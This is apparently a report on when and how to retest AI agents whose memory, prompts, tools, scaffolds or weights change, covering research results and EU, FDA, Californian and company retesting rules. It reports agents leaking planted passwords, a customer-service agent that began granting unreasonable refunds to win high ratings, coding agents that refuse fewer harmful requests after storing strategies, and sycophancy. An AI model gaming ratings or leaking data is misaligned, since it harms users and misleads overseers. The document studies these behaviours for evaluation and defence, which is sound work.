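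The average can also stay the same while many individual answers change. On a set of factual questions Gringras included as a control, map-reduce changed whether the answer was correct for 31% of the items, but the average moved by less than one point. Which items changed may matter for a safety test, because an agent that now refuses to insult a customer but has started to delete files without asking can have the same score as before.

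Testers can isolate the effect of a change by running the old and new versions of the agent on the same tasks on the same day, and repeating both several times. Comparing a new score with one from last month's report mixes the effect of the change with ordinary noise and anything else the developer has altered since. Even several hundred tasks may be too few to compare how often the versions take rare but serious actions, and testers will learn more about these by reading the records of what each version tried to do.

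## Memory: an agent whose record grows while its weights stay fixed

An agent with memory can change between two test runs even if nobody edits its weights, system prompt, tools or scaffold. It stores new text between the runs, and that text can alter what it does next.

### How a message reaches a later prompt

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, write the process as two equations. When a user sends message $u_t$, the agent gives answer $a_t$ and then updates its memory $M_t$:

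$$a_t=\pi_\theta\big(u_t,\,W_t,\,R(M_t,u_t)\big),\qquad M_{t+1}=\mathrm{WRITE}(M_t,W_t,u_t,a_t).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model with fixed weights $\theta$, $W_t$ is the recent part of the current conversation, and $R$ retrieves the stored entries that seem relevant to the new message. Only the memory carries over to the next session.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant in a medical practice that, over several months, stores notes about patient A's diabetes treatment and her family's heart disease. Later patient B, who also has diabetes, asks about medication. Many scaffolds turn the question and the stored notes into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and retrieve the notes whose numbers are closest. The notes about patient A match well, so the scaffold copies them into the prompt next to patient B's question,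 and the model repeats some of them in its reply, even though no single step malfunctioned.

Memory systems differ in what they write and retrieve. The simplest keep a fixed number of recent items and return them all. Others keep everything and return the closest matches. Still others have a model write summaries, and some of these discard the original text. In OpenClaw, an agent that works on the user's own computer, memory is a set of plain text files that the agent reads and edits itself.

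Editing such files can change a specific behaviour. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents in a simulated world with 12 blocks, enough for two towers. Almost all of them discovered that throwing a rock hard enough produces more blocks. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's memory files, it built two towers on average instead of six, while its scores on three other goals did not change. This is the third step of the causal test, applied to a few lines of stored text.

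### The same question with and without memory

An agent's unsafe answers can increase over time for reasons other than memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent with memory on 1,867 messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Both this agent and one without memory accumulated unsafe answers, because the emails changed as the collapse approached.

The researchers therefore kept the test questions fixed and varied only the stored history. They reset the agent, replayed the first 200 interactions, froze the memory so that testing could not add to it, and asked 40 questions. Then they reset it again and replayed the first 400, and so on. The same model also answered each question without any memory. They counted an unsafe answer as caused by memory only if

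1. the answer with memory was unsafe,
2. the answer without memory was safe, and
3. they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved.

In one case, an agent read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000, and summarised this as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. The second condition excludes promises the model would have made anyway, and the third condition guards against counting a chance difference between two runs.

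| Agent | History | Violations caused by memory |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistants that search their whole history, invented emails | Streams of about 4,000 interactions | Rose to about 30–50% |
| Office assistant with short-term memory, invented emails | The same streams | Flat, often 10–20% |
| Office assistants, Enron emails | Individual mailboxes | About 5–15%, with a similar upward trend |
| GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw | 0 to 20,000 tokens | Rose to 10% |
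| GPT-5.4 in SecLaw, a similar platform | 0 to 20,000 tokens | Rose to 30% |

The researchers chose office questions on which at least one memory system had already failed in a pilot, so the office figures don't estimate how often real users would encounter a violation. Randomly chosen questions gave lower rates but the same upward trend.

The model that judged the office answers also produced many false positives. In an audit of 855 pairs of answers, it attributed 161 violations to memory, and a human agreed with only 81. It flagged about 10% of the pairs in which the human did not attribute a violation to memory, so much of the flat rate for short-term memory could be judging error. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors don't depend on the length of the history and so can't explain the rise. That is plausible for most of the errors, but in more than a third of the disagreements,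 the model flagged a nonexistent leak or labeled a user's own data as someone else's, and such errors might become more common as memory fills up.

The tests on OpenClaw and SecLaw avoid this problem. The researchers planted unique strings as passwords and searched the agent's output, files and logs for them. The tests covered GPT-5.4 and three Claude models, and violations increased with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the steepest rise and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. There were only 20 tasks, so GPT-5.4's violation rates of 10% and 30% represent two and six violations.

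In these tests, the dangerous entry was a note the agent had written about how to do the task. It stayed the same while the amount of routine developer conversation around it grew. Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that the extra text dilutes the model's attention to safety, and that frequent talk of configurations and services makes exposing a password seem normal. Replacing that conversation with the same amount of text about cooking would help separate these explanations.

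Shuffling the office interactions did not remove the upward trend, although it greatly lowered the rate for one system that stores memories in a tree. The amount and content of the history seem to matter more than its order. Systems that searched the whole history by meaning got worse fastest, so widening the search is a change worth testing, as are other edits to a scaffold.

### Learning from rewarded mistakes

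An agent can also store lessons from its own work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) study self-evolving agents, which update their memory, tools, workflow or weights from experience, and use "misevolution" to mean updates that lead to unintended harm. In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote down strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. With these strategies in its prompt and its weights unchanged, the share of harmful code requests it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. A control with unrelated text of the same length would have shown how much of the drop came from the strategies' content.

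The change can be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and asked the agent ten test questions every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. The logs record that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Ten questions per test is a small sample, but the logs make this explanation convincing.

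*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with memories that mixed correct and misleading entries. The misleading ones were mostly accurate but left out a warning or generalised too far, like a note that coffee cured someone's migraine. The benchmark has 108 cases that ask for advice and 83 that involve tools. Each case has three rounds of related questions, and the agent's answers go into its memory. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about cautious answers. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for two models.

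| Task and model | Memory | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 27% | 32% | 21% |
| | Mixed entries | 67% | 55% | 55% |
| | Mixed entries and biased feedback | 66% | 72% | 80% |
| Tools, Qwen3-32B | None | 78% | 83% | 89% |
| | Mixed entries | 77% | 87% | 89% |
| | Mixed entries and biased feedback | 78% | 86% | 92% |

Misleading memories more than doubled Gemini's rate of unsafe advice. They made almost no difference to Qwen on the tool tasks, probably because the tools in those tasks return private or misleading material whether or not the agent has a memory.

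The tool tasks have the same problem as the Enron emails. Qwen's rate rose from 78% to 89% without any memory, so the later questions are harder, and a rise from round to round is not evidence that memory is making the agent worse. Comparing runs within the same round avoids this problem. Averaged over all nine models and both kinds of task, about 88% of round-three answers were unsafe with biased feedback and about 80% without it. The feedback therefore did some harm, though the memories had been misleading from the start.

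Xie and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling Gemini to evaluate its memories critically lowered its rate of unsafe advice in round one from 67% to 46%. Giving it web search and a tool for correcting memory entries lowered the rate to 19%. That is below the 27% it had without memory, so the web search probably helped with more than bad memories. On the tool tasks, where Gemini had no web search, the correction tool lowered its rate only from 75% to 54%. Shao and colleagues told their coding agent to treat memories as references and not as rules, which raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

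### From a note to a rule or a skill

Stored text can gain influence without any change in its wording. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces an instruction to choose the fastest option for a user even if it costs more. The instruction starts as an unverified claim on a web page. Once it is in long-term memory, it becomes a preference that the agent may apply to later requests. The agent can then write it into a skill, which is a stored procedure for repeating a task, or into a workflow that directs many tasks. By then it can affect purchases the user never discussed.

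Summarizing notes can remove the limits on them. Several notes that a user wants short answers in one project can become a general preference for short answers, and "the customer may prefer email; verify before sending" can reach another agent as an order to send the email. Chen and colleagues recommend checking a stored item's permissions again whenever it takes on a new role, because an agent that is allowed to remember something may not be allowed to act on it.

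*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) tests agents that write a skill from an earlier success and reuse it later. Chen and colleagues report that all 21 configurations in the benchmark wrote unsafe skills, 19 later retrieved them, and 15 still caused harm in a fresh session. An operator who checked only for harm in the fresh session would have cleared six configurations that had already written unsafe skills.

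### What deletion leaves behind

It may be hard to repair an unsafe agent by deleting the memory that made it unsafe. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems, as well as models that reread the whole conversation, on 135 requests to forget something. To pass, an agent had to lose the information even under attempts to extract it, keep unrelated memories, and still be able to learn similar facts. No system passed more than two of the 135 requests (1.5%).

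The standard is strict, because a single wrong answer about an unrelated fact fails every request in that conversation. But most systems also did badly on the separate measures. Many had no way to delete anything in response to a message, so they stored the request to forget like any other message. LangMem deleted material when it ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, but it also lost facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including the user's street address.

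Even a successful deletion can leave copies behind. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave one instance of an agent a secret code, let the scaffold summarise its memory and then deleted the original record. A matched instance never saw the code. One direct question recovered the code from the first instance in about two thirds of cases and never from the second. This is not surprising, because the summary repeated the code word for word. But in another test the code survived only as parts in separate records, and three models still put it back together in 62% to 99% of cases.

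Deleting every summary that drew on the original record reduced recovery to zero. This was possible because the benchmark keeps a complete list of each summary's sources, which a real agent may not have. *MemCut* (2026) tested secrets that are hinted at across many conversations. After the researchers deleted the disclosure and ten other messages, a model given the remaining evidence could still work out 39% to 76% of the secrets.

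Deleted material also survives in skills. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which 80% of attacks that worked through a skill continued after someone deleted the poisoned records behind it. Corrections have the same problem. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) points out that summaries, cached outputs and skills can stay in use after their source has changed.

Restoring an old version of the whole memory is easier than removing one item from it. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that keeps every past version and marks the one in use, which lets an operator audit how the memory developed. However, the old versions may still contain text that a user wanted to delete.

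### A criminal record that the agent reads

An agent's memory, like a criminal record, accumulates and reflects past conduct, but an operator can erase it, copy it into many other agents or restore an earlier version.

A criminal record predicts reoffending whether or not the person reads it. An agent, however, reads its memory before it acts, and experimenters have changed agents' behaviour by changing the contents of their memory. A memory entry can therefore be a causal risk factor in Kraemer's sense, unlike a past offence, which nobody can undo to test whether the risk of reoffending changes.

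That makes memory a dynamic factor, but the speed at which it changes risk varies. In the office assistants, risk rose over hundreds of interactions, as it might with a stable factor. In the customer-service agent, one rewarded refund was apparently enough to change behaviour within ten rounds, which is closer to an acute factor. Memory also differs between users, so two people using the same release may have agents with quite different risks after a month.

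### Testing an agent that changes through use

When an agent writes to its memory, no version number changes. If an operator retests only after a new release, whether its own or the developer's, an agent could accumulate a year of history without being tested. The operator has three main alternatives, which it can combine.

It makes more sense to schedule retests by number of interactions than by days, because one agent may handle as many emails in a day as another does in a month. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested every 200 interactions, but they chose that interval for an experiment, and nobody has shown that it is right for a deployed agent. A test of forty questions can also miss a problem. If memory gave each question an independent 5% chance of an unsafe answer, all forty answers would still be safe about 13% of the time. The refund case suggests also testing after certain events, such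 as when the agent writes a new rule or skill.

Between tests, an operator could screen what the agent retrieves. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the question and the retrieved entries before the model answers. It caught 97% to 98% of the violations in two sets of invented emails, but judging by its scores, roughly half of its alarms were false.

Testing saved copies of the memory gives more information. The operator can run the same questions on each copy and on the agent without memory, and the questions don't end up in a real user's history. Saved copies can also help find the cause of a change. If the agent was safe after 600 interactions and unsafe after 800, the operator can test the copy from 700, then 650 or 750, and keep halving the gap. As long as the agent stays unsafe once it has become so, about eight tests will find the interaction after which it became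 unsafe. Erasing that entry from a copy will show whether it was the cause. An operator with thousands of users could test a random sample of memories plus the longest ones, though users' memories may contain private information that they have not agreed to share with testers.

Frozen copies can't show how an agent's future answers will shape its memory. To catch something like the refund problem before it happens, the operator would have to run a copy through many simulated interactions while letting it keep writing to memory.

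The third alternative is to reset the agent regularly, either to an empty memory or to a saved one that has passed its tests. Short-term memory does something similar by continually dropping old items, which may be why its violation rate stayed flat. But a reset has to include the skills, summaries and cached files the agent has produced, and it can't retract anything the agent has already passed to other agents or written into shared documents. The user also loses whatever useful things the agent had learned. Restoring a saved memory loses less than emptying it, but can bring back outdated facts, such as an old address. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that stale information was a cause of violations.

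## Rules that say when a changed system must be tested again

Operators can often choose when to test an agent with memory, but law and company policy sometimes dictate the timing. The EU's AI Act, US medical device rules and a Californian statute all specify when a changed system needs a new assessment or a new public report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar conditions in their safety policies. The main difficulty is deciding how large a change must be to trigger these requirements.

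### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act's most detailed requirements apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples such as software that sorts job applications and systems that score people for credit. Before such a system goes on the market, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight.

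Article 43(4) of the Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) sets out the definition. A change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. (CERRE is a think tank, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that supported or advised on the series to which the paper belongs.)

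CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also starts using it to decide on promotions, feeds it attendance data and adds video analysis, the modification is probably substantial. The retailer would then become the provider of the modified system and have to arrange the new assessment.

Smaller changes are harder to classify. If the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights on the vendor's settings page, no code or training data changes, but different people may reach the shortlist. If the vendor replaces the underlying language model, the system's accuracy may change a lot. Whether the replacement counts as substantial depends partly on which changes the provider anticipated in the first assessment, so a provider can reduce the number of later reassessments by defining the first assessment broadly.

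The definition rightly depends on a change's effects, but a provider may not know those effects until it has run the tests. Recital 128, an explanatory passage in the Act, is more helpful because it calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. On that reading, a good reason to expect an effect is enough to require a new assessment, and experiments on similar agents could provide that reason.

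A new assessment doesn't have to repeat every test. CERRE cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, which lets a manufacturer keep its test results for any aspect of a product that the modification did not affect. An engineer can usually tell which parts of a machine's behavior a new motor affects. It is much harder to tell what fine-tuning affects in a model, since training on insecure code can change its answers about medicine.

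Small updates may also add up to a large change. CERRE suggests that the Commission's AI Office could consider a periodic check for this, though it warns that the check would raise companies' costs.

The main high-risk rules do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation did not amend the definition of substantial modification or Article 43(4).

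The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't cover a system that was already on the market when they started to apply, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Providers of other systems therefore have a reason to launch before the rules apply and then avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make the system safer.

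The 2026 regulation also gives more rights to a company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's system. The original provider must tell the company about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing, unless the original provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. But CERRE finds that the Act mostly doesn't specify how companies should notify each other of modifications, so an operator could still miss a change like those to GPT-4o or Grok.

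### Planning changes in advance

Article 43(4) has an exemption for systems that continue to learn after going on the market. Changes to such a system are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the first assessment. CERRE thinks this could cover a system that learns from its users, as long as its performance stays within the limits the provider assessed.

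The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has a more detailed arrangement called a predetermined change control plan. Congress gave these plans an explicit legal basis in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI software in December 2024. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device, and the FDA reviews the two together. A plan has three parts:

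- The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer expects to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, including the results each test must reach.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination.

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining for a new make of scanner if the new version finds at least 92% of the strokes in a fixed test set and does no worse than the old version in any age group. A version that finds 93% and passes the age-group test can go to hospitals without a new application, but one that finds 90% can't be released under the plan. A version that also marks possible tumours would fall outside the plan because it would have a new intended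 use.

Changes outside the plan follow the ordinary rules. For most moderate-risk devices, the manufacturer must submit a new application if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it substantially alters the intended use. Changes to the plan itself generally require FDA review too.

Setting the tests and pass marks beforehand stops a company from choosing a convenient test after seeing the results. But the tests cover only the effects the company expected when it wrote the plan. A plan written by the people who launched the sycophantic GPT-4o would probably not have included a test for sycophancy.

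A planned change can also cause problems in another system. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates patients' risk before surgery and another, which monitors them afterwards, uses that rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm. If the first system's provider recalibrates it as planned, the alarms may become less reliable, even though the monitoring system itself has not changed. The recalibration may not count as a substantial modification of either system, so the rules might not require anyone to test the two together.

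These plans suit products whose next few changes a manufacturer can list. An operator that rewrites prompts every week could not describe each new version in advance, but could describe the kinds of edits it expects and the tests each kind must pass.

### One third of the original compute

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These rules already apply, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, this happens when the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The guidelines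 are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

Crossing the threshold does not always lead to new safety tests. For most models, the new provider's duties concern documentation, copyright and a summary of the training data, and cover only the modification. The provider must also evaluate the model for serious risks if the model counts as having "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations.

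The threshold also doesn't apply to a developer that retrains its own model. The guidelines treat the retrained model as the same model at a later stage in its lifecycle, and the developer of a model with systemic risk has to keep assessing those risks throughout that lifecycle.

A rough calculation shows how high the threshold is. Training a network with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations. If the modifier trains the whole of the same network, the parameters cancel:

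$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}}\approx\frac{6ND_{\text{modification}}}{6ND_{\text{original}}}=\frac{D_{\text{modification}}}{D_{\text{original}}}.$$

For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would have to use more than 5 trillion to cross the threshold. The 6,000 examples of insecure code that made GPT-4o misbehave would come to about 3 million tokens at 500 tokens each, which is less than a millionth of that threshold.

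The best argument for a compute threshold is that it is clear. A company can work out before training whether it will exceed the threshold, and a regulator can check this against records of which chips the company used and for how long. Two people are much more likely to agree on how much compute was used than on whether a change "affects compliance". The threshold also spares thousands of small developers from duties they could hardly meet. Since large amounts of extra training tend to make models more capable, compute is a reasonable first screen for dangerous new abilities. According to *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, the Commission expects a model modified this heavily to change significantly.

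The argument against a compute-based rule is that a change's effect on behaviour need not be proportional to the compute it uses. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, extra training equal to about 0.2% of base training greatly lowered or raised a model's rate of misaligned choices, depending on which documents were used. Changes to prompts, tools or memory can also alter behaviour without any training.

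Orrick points out that the guidelines do not specify whether the compute used in successive modifications is added together. A company that made four changes, each using 10% of the original compute, would use 40% in total without any single change crossing the threshold. Companies modifying a model may also not know how much compute was used to train it, because developers often keep that figure secret. If they can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold for a model with systemic risk at a third of $10^{25}$ operations. For a model trained with $5\times10^{26}$ operations, that is 50 times lower than the threshold based on its actual training compute.

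The one-third rule is a defensible way to decide who must write the documentation, and compute is only an indicative criterion, so the Commission could still consider other evidence. If the rule were used to decide when to retest, it would miss nearly every change that mattered in earlier experiments. A regulator could reasonably require tests above a compute threshold, but should not assume that a change below it is safe.

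### California's SB 53 and the companies' own policies

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Unlike the EU guidelines, it states that later fine-tuning and other material modifications count towards the total. These developers must publish a transparency report with basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, whenever they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role of any outside evaluators.

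The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer largely decides for itself when a modified model needs a new report, but it must explain how it decides in a published safety framework. Large developers must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule.

The three companies' policies concentrate on a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Early versions relied heavily on "effective compute", which adjusts the amount of computing for improvements in training methods. Later versions rely more on judgements about what a model can do:

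| Company | Earlier triggers for testing | Later triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Effective compute more than doubles (2023) | A new frontier model, an unexpectedly large gain from a smaller update, or a change in deployment that makes the old report inapplicable (2025) |
| Anthropic | Effective compute rises fourfold, or six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements accumulate (2024) | Risk reports every three to six months, with an extra discussion when it releases a significantly more capable model (2026) |
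| Google DeepMind | Effective compute rises sixfold, or three months of fine-tuning progress accumulate (2024) | First release of a new frontier model, then later versions with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance (2025) |

The companies' early compute thresholds differed by a factor of three, which suggests that nobody had measured how much compute makes new tests necessary. Anthropic explained that it counted fine-tuning in calendar months because it had no better way to measure the effect of fine-tuning. The six-month interval for rescoring STABLE-2007 had a similar weakness.

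The later triggers make more sense for dangerous abilities but are less precise, and the company decides what counts as "significant" or "meaningful". They also depend mainly on gains in ability. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model more sycophantic but not notably more capable, so such a policy would probably not have required new tests, and any tests it did require would have covered other dangers.

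### Four changes under each rule

Suppose a company builds a recruitment agent on a leading model. The agent ranks applicants, answers their questions and remembers earlier conversations. The company then fine-tunes the model on 5,000 past conversations, rewrites the system prompt and adds a payment tool that reimburses travel costs. Meanwhile the agent accumulates six months of memory.

The table shows whether each change would trigger a new assessment or report once the EU's high-risk rules apply. The FDA row covers similar changes to a hypothetical agent that is a medical device, and the last four rows cover the hypothetical case where the model's developer makes the changes to its own agent. The entries are interpretations of the rules' wording, not rulings.

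| Rule | Small fine-tune | Rewritten prompt | Payment tool | Six months of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | If unplanned and it affects compliance | If unplanned and it affects compliance | If unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Exempt if planned and assessed, otherwise uncertain |
| EU, one-third threshold | No | No | No | No |
| FDA | If it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, unless a plan covers it | As for the fine-tune | Only if it could affect the medical function | Uncertain unless a plan covers it |
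| SB 53 | Depends on the developer's criteria | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| OpenAI (2025) | Only after an unexpectedly large gain in ability | Probably not | If the old report no longer applies | Probably not |
| Anthropic (2026) | No separate trigger | No separate trigger | No separate trigger | No separate trigger |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | If performance improves materially | Probably not | Uncertain | Probably not |

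The payment tool is the easiest change to spot, because someone adds it deliberately and it extends what the agent can do. CERRE lists external tools among the changes that may affect compliance, along with fine-tuning, agent scaffolding and system prompts that unlock new capabilities. The fine-tune and the new prompt could also fall under the EU and FDA rules, but only if the company suspects that these changes matter. A company that sees its new prompt as a change of tone may never check whether the rules apply.

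Changes to an agent's memory fit the rules worst because nobody decides to make them and they have no release date. The EU exemption might cover them, since Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which an agent can do with stored notes while its weights stay fixed. To use the exemption, the provider would have to assess the effects of memory beforehand and set limits, for instance on what the agent may store. If the provider never considered memory, the exemption would not apply, and it is unclear when the accumulated notes would become a substantial modification.

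The result also depends heavily on the agent's purpose. If the same company used the agent to handle customers' complaints, the agent would probably not be classed as high-risk, and none of the four changes would require a new EU conformity assessment. This would be true even if the payment tool could send thousands of euros to the wrong people.

The company probably could not avoid the high-risk rules by splitting the recruitment work among several small agents. Draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, treat linked systems as one when their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. The rules are less clear when an office assistant that nobody intended for recruitment starts comparing candidates on its own initiative. CERRE considers the current rule poorly suited to such cases because it depends on someone having changed the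 system's purpose. The assistant also has no earlier conformity assessment to compare its new behaviour against, so its operator would have to decide for itself what to test and when.

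## Which tests to repeat after which change

An operator that has to decide for itself which tests to repeat can start from the evidence on each part of the agent. Four kinds of test are relevant. Capability tests measure what the agent can do. Refusal tests check whether it refuses harmful requests but accepts harmless ones. Cooperation tests measure how it acts when its goals partly conflict with other agents' goals. Long-task tests track how it behaves when it uses tools over many steps, including whether it stays within its permissions.

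The ratings of evidence in the table, and the order of the tests, are judgements and not measurements.

| Layer | Who changes it | How fast | Cost of reversal | Causal evidence | Nearest forensic type | Tests to repeat, most urgent first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Developer | Months to train, a day or two to swap in | Low while the developer still serves the old model; afterwards the operator can't reverse it | Moderate: controlled experiments, but on small models | Static until replaced, then a new person | All four, as for a new agent |
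| Post-training or fine-tuning | Developer, or anyone with the weights or a fine-tuning service | Hours to months to train, a day or two to release | Low with a copy of the old weights, otherwise high and uncertain | Strong: many experiments changed only the training data | Stable while in training, acute on release | Refusal, long tasks, cooperation, capability |
| System prompt | Operator | Minutes | Almost nothing, unless memory has preserved its effects | Strong: many experiments changed only the prompt | Acute | Cooperation, refusal, long tasks, capability |
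| Tools | Operator or supplier | Minutes to days | Low for the tool, but payments and messages may be irreversible | Moderate: tool access changes refusals, for reasons only partly known | Acute, like access to a weapon | Long tasks, refusal, capability, cooperation |
| Scaffold | Operator or supplier | Hours to weeks | Low if the operator keeps old versions | Strong for whole scaffolds, weak for single parts | Acute | Refusal, long tasks, capability, cooperation |
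| Memory | The agent in use, its users, the operator | Every session | Low for restoring a saved copy, high for removing one item | Moderate: same questions with and without memory, but few tasks | None: it accumulates like a record, but people can erase it | Long tasks, refusal, cooperation, capability |

All four kinds of test appear in every row, and only their order differs, so an operator can't use the speed of a change or its forensic type to decide which tests to leave out. How hard the change is to reverse is more useful, because it helps the operator decide when to test. An operator can release a new prompt to a few users and finish testing while they use it, since restoring the old text takes minutes. The operator should finish testing a payment tool before anyone uses it.

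### Skipping only what a change cannot affect

Software engineers have a similar problem with regression testing, which means rerunning a program's tests after the program changes. Running all of them after every edit can take too long. *A Safe, Efficient Regression Test Selection Technique* (Rothermel and Harrold, 1997) describes a way to choose which tests to repeat. The paper defines a selection method as safe if it selects every existing test that could reveal a fault in the changed program.

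Their method represents a program as a graph in which each statement is a point, with arrows to the statements that can run next. It records which arrows each test follows. After an edit, it compares the old and new graphs from the start and selects every test that reached a point where they first differ.

One of their examples is a program that averages the numbers in a file. It has three tests: an empty file, a file containing 1, 2 and 3, and a file with a negative number, which should produce an error message. If a programmer changes only the error message, only the test with the negative number runs the new code. The other two tests would run the same statements as before, so repeating them would be pointless. But if the programmer adds a check at the start of the program, all three tests run it, so the method selects all of them.

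The guarantee also requires what Rothermel and Harrold call controlled regression testing, in which everything else that could affect the result stays the same.

AI agents rarely meet either condition for skipping a test. A model uses its weights to compute everything it writes. The system prompt comes before every conversation, and a scaffold usually includes a tool's description in every call, even if the model doesn't use the tool. If the weights, system prompt or a tool description changes, any test that calls the model therefore uses the changed part, and a safe method selects every such test.

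Keeping everything else the same is hard too. According to *Chronicle* (2026), a model's output can vary between identical runs even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, and tools may read outside data that has changed since the last run. So a record of the steps an agent took last time is only a rough guide to the code it will run next time.

An operator can still skip a test if the model and its settings are unchanged, the model would receive exactly the same text as before, and the same code would handle its output. This helps most when an agent's memory has grown, because the operator can run the retrieval step alone, which takes little compute. If retrieval returns the same entries as last time for 30 of 40 test questions, only the other 10 need new answers. This is less certain to save work on long tasks, because an agent may retrieve a new entry halfway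 through.

Replaying recorded runs can also reduce the model calls needed to test some scaffold changes. *Chronicle* describes a system that runs new code at chosen points and takes everything else from the record. On six recorded failures, a full replay made no model calls and gave identical results 20 times. An operator that has fixed its scaffold's refund check could replay an old incident through the new check with few or no model calls. After a prompt edit, the model has to run again because the recorded answers come from a model that read the old prompt.

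### Changes that raise the average and still do damage

If a change could affect nearly every test, the operator has to decide which to run first. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) show in *CASPER* that an overall score from a quick sample is a poor basis for that decision. They tested changes to an agent that fixes software bugs, using a standard set of 500 tasks. They grouped tasks with similar behaviour and results, then counted how many groups did worse.

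| Change | Success before | Success after | Groups that did worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded instructions for handing in finished work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for issuing commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |
| Different model family | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Larger model from the same family | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |

The agent's own developers wrote the first edit, which looks harmless. They renamed the command for submitting work and told the agent to finish all reading, editing and testing before using it.

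Some of the groups probably scored worse by chance. In most groups, the old version had solved nearly all or almost none of the tasks, and a perfect score can only fall. Rerunning the unchanged agent would show how many groups' scores fall without any change to the agent. A loss of 5.8 points over 500 tasks is harder to attribute to chance.

Muse and colleagues also tried to predict which groups a change had damaged. They ran one to four tasks from each group on the new version, then ranked the groups by signs of trouble in the logs, such as the agent switching back and forth between exploring and editing code. With four tasks per group, the best rankings scored about 0.6, where a rough calculation puts a random order at 0.5 and a perfect order at 0.75. That is a modest improvement over random, and it required running 208 of the 500 tasks, four from each of 52 groups.

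### A small set to run after every change

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a small, frozen set of tests of core tasks and past failures. The set runs automatically whenever the model version, the prompt template, the retrieval method or a large part of the stored documents changes. The tester looks for broken rules, such as a weaker refusal or a new factual error, and ignores changes in wording.

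Edits meant to improve a prompt also call for repeat tests. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), adding general-purpose rules to a prompt lowered some scores, including those for following instructions about citing documents. A newer model can also introduce new faults. *ReCatcher* (2025), which tests generated Python code, found that GPT-4o handled missing imports worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

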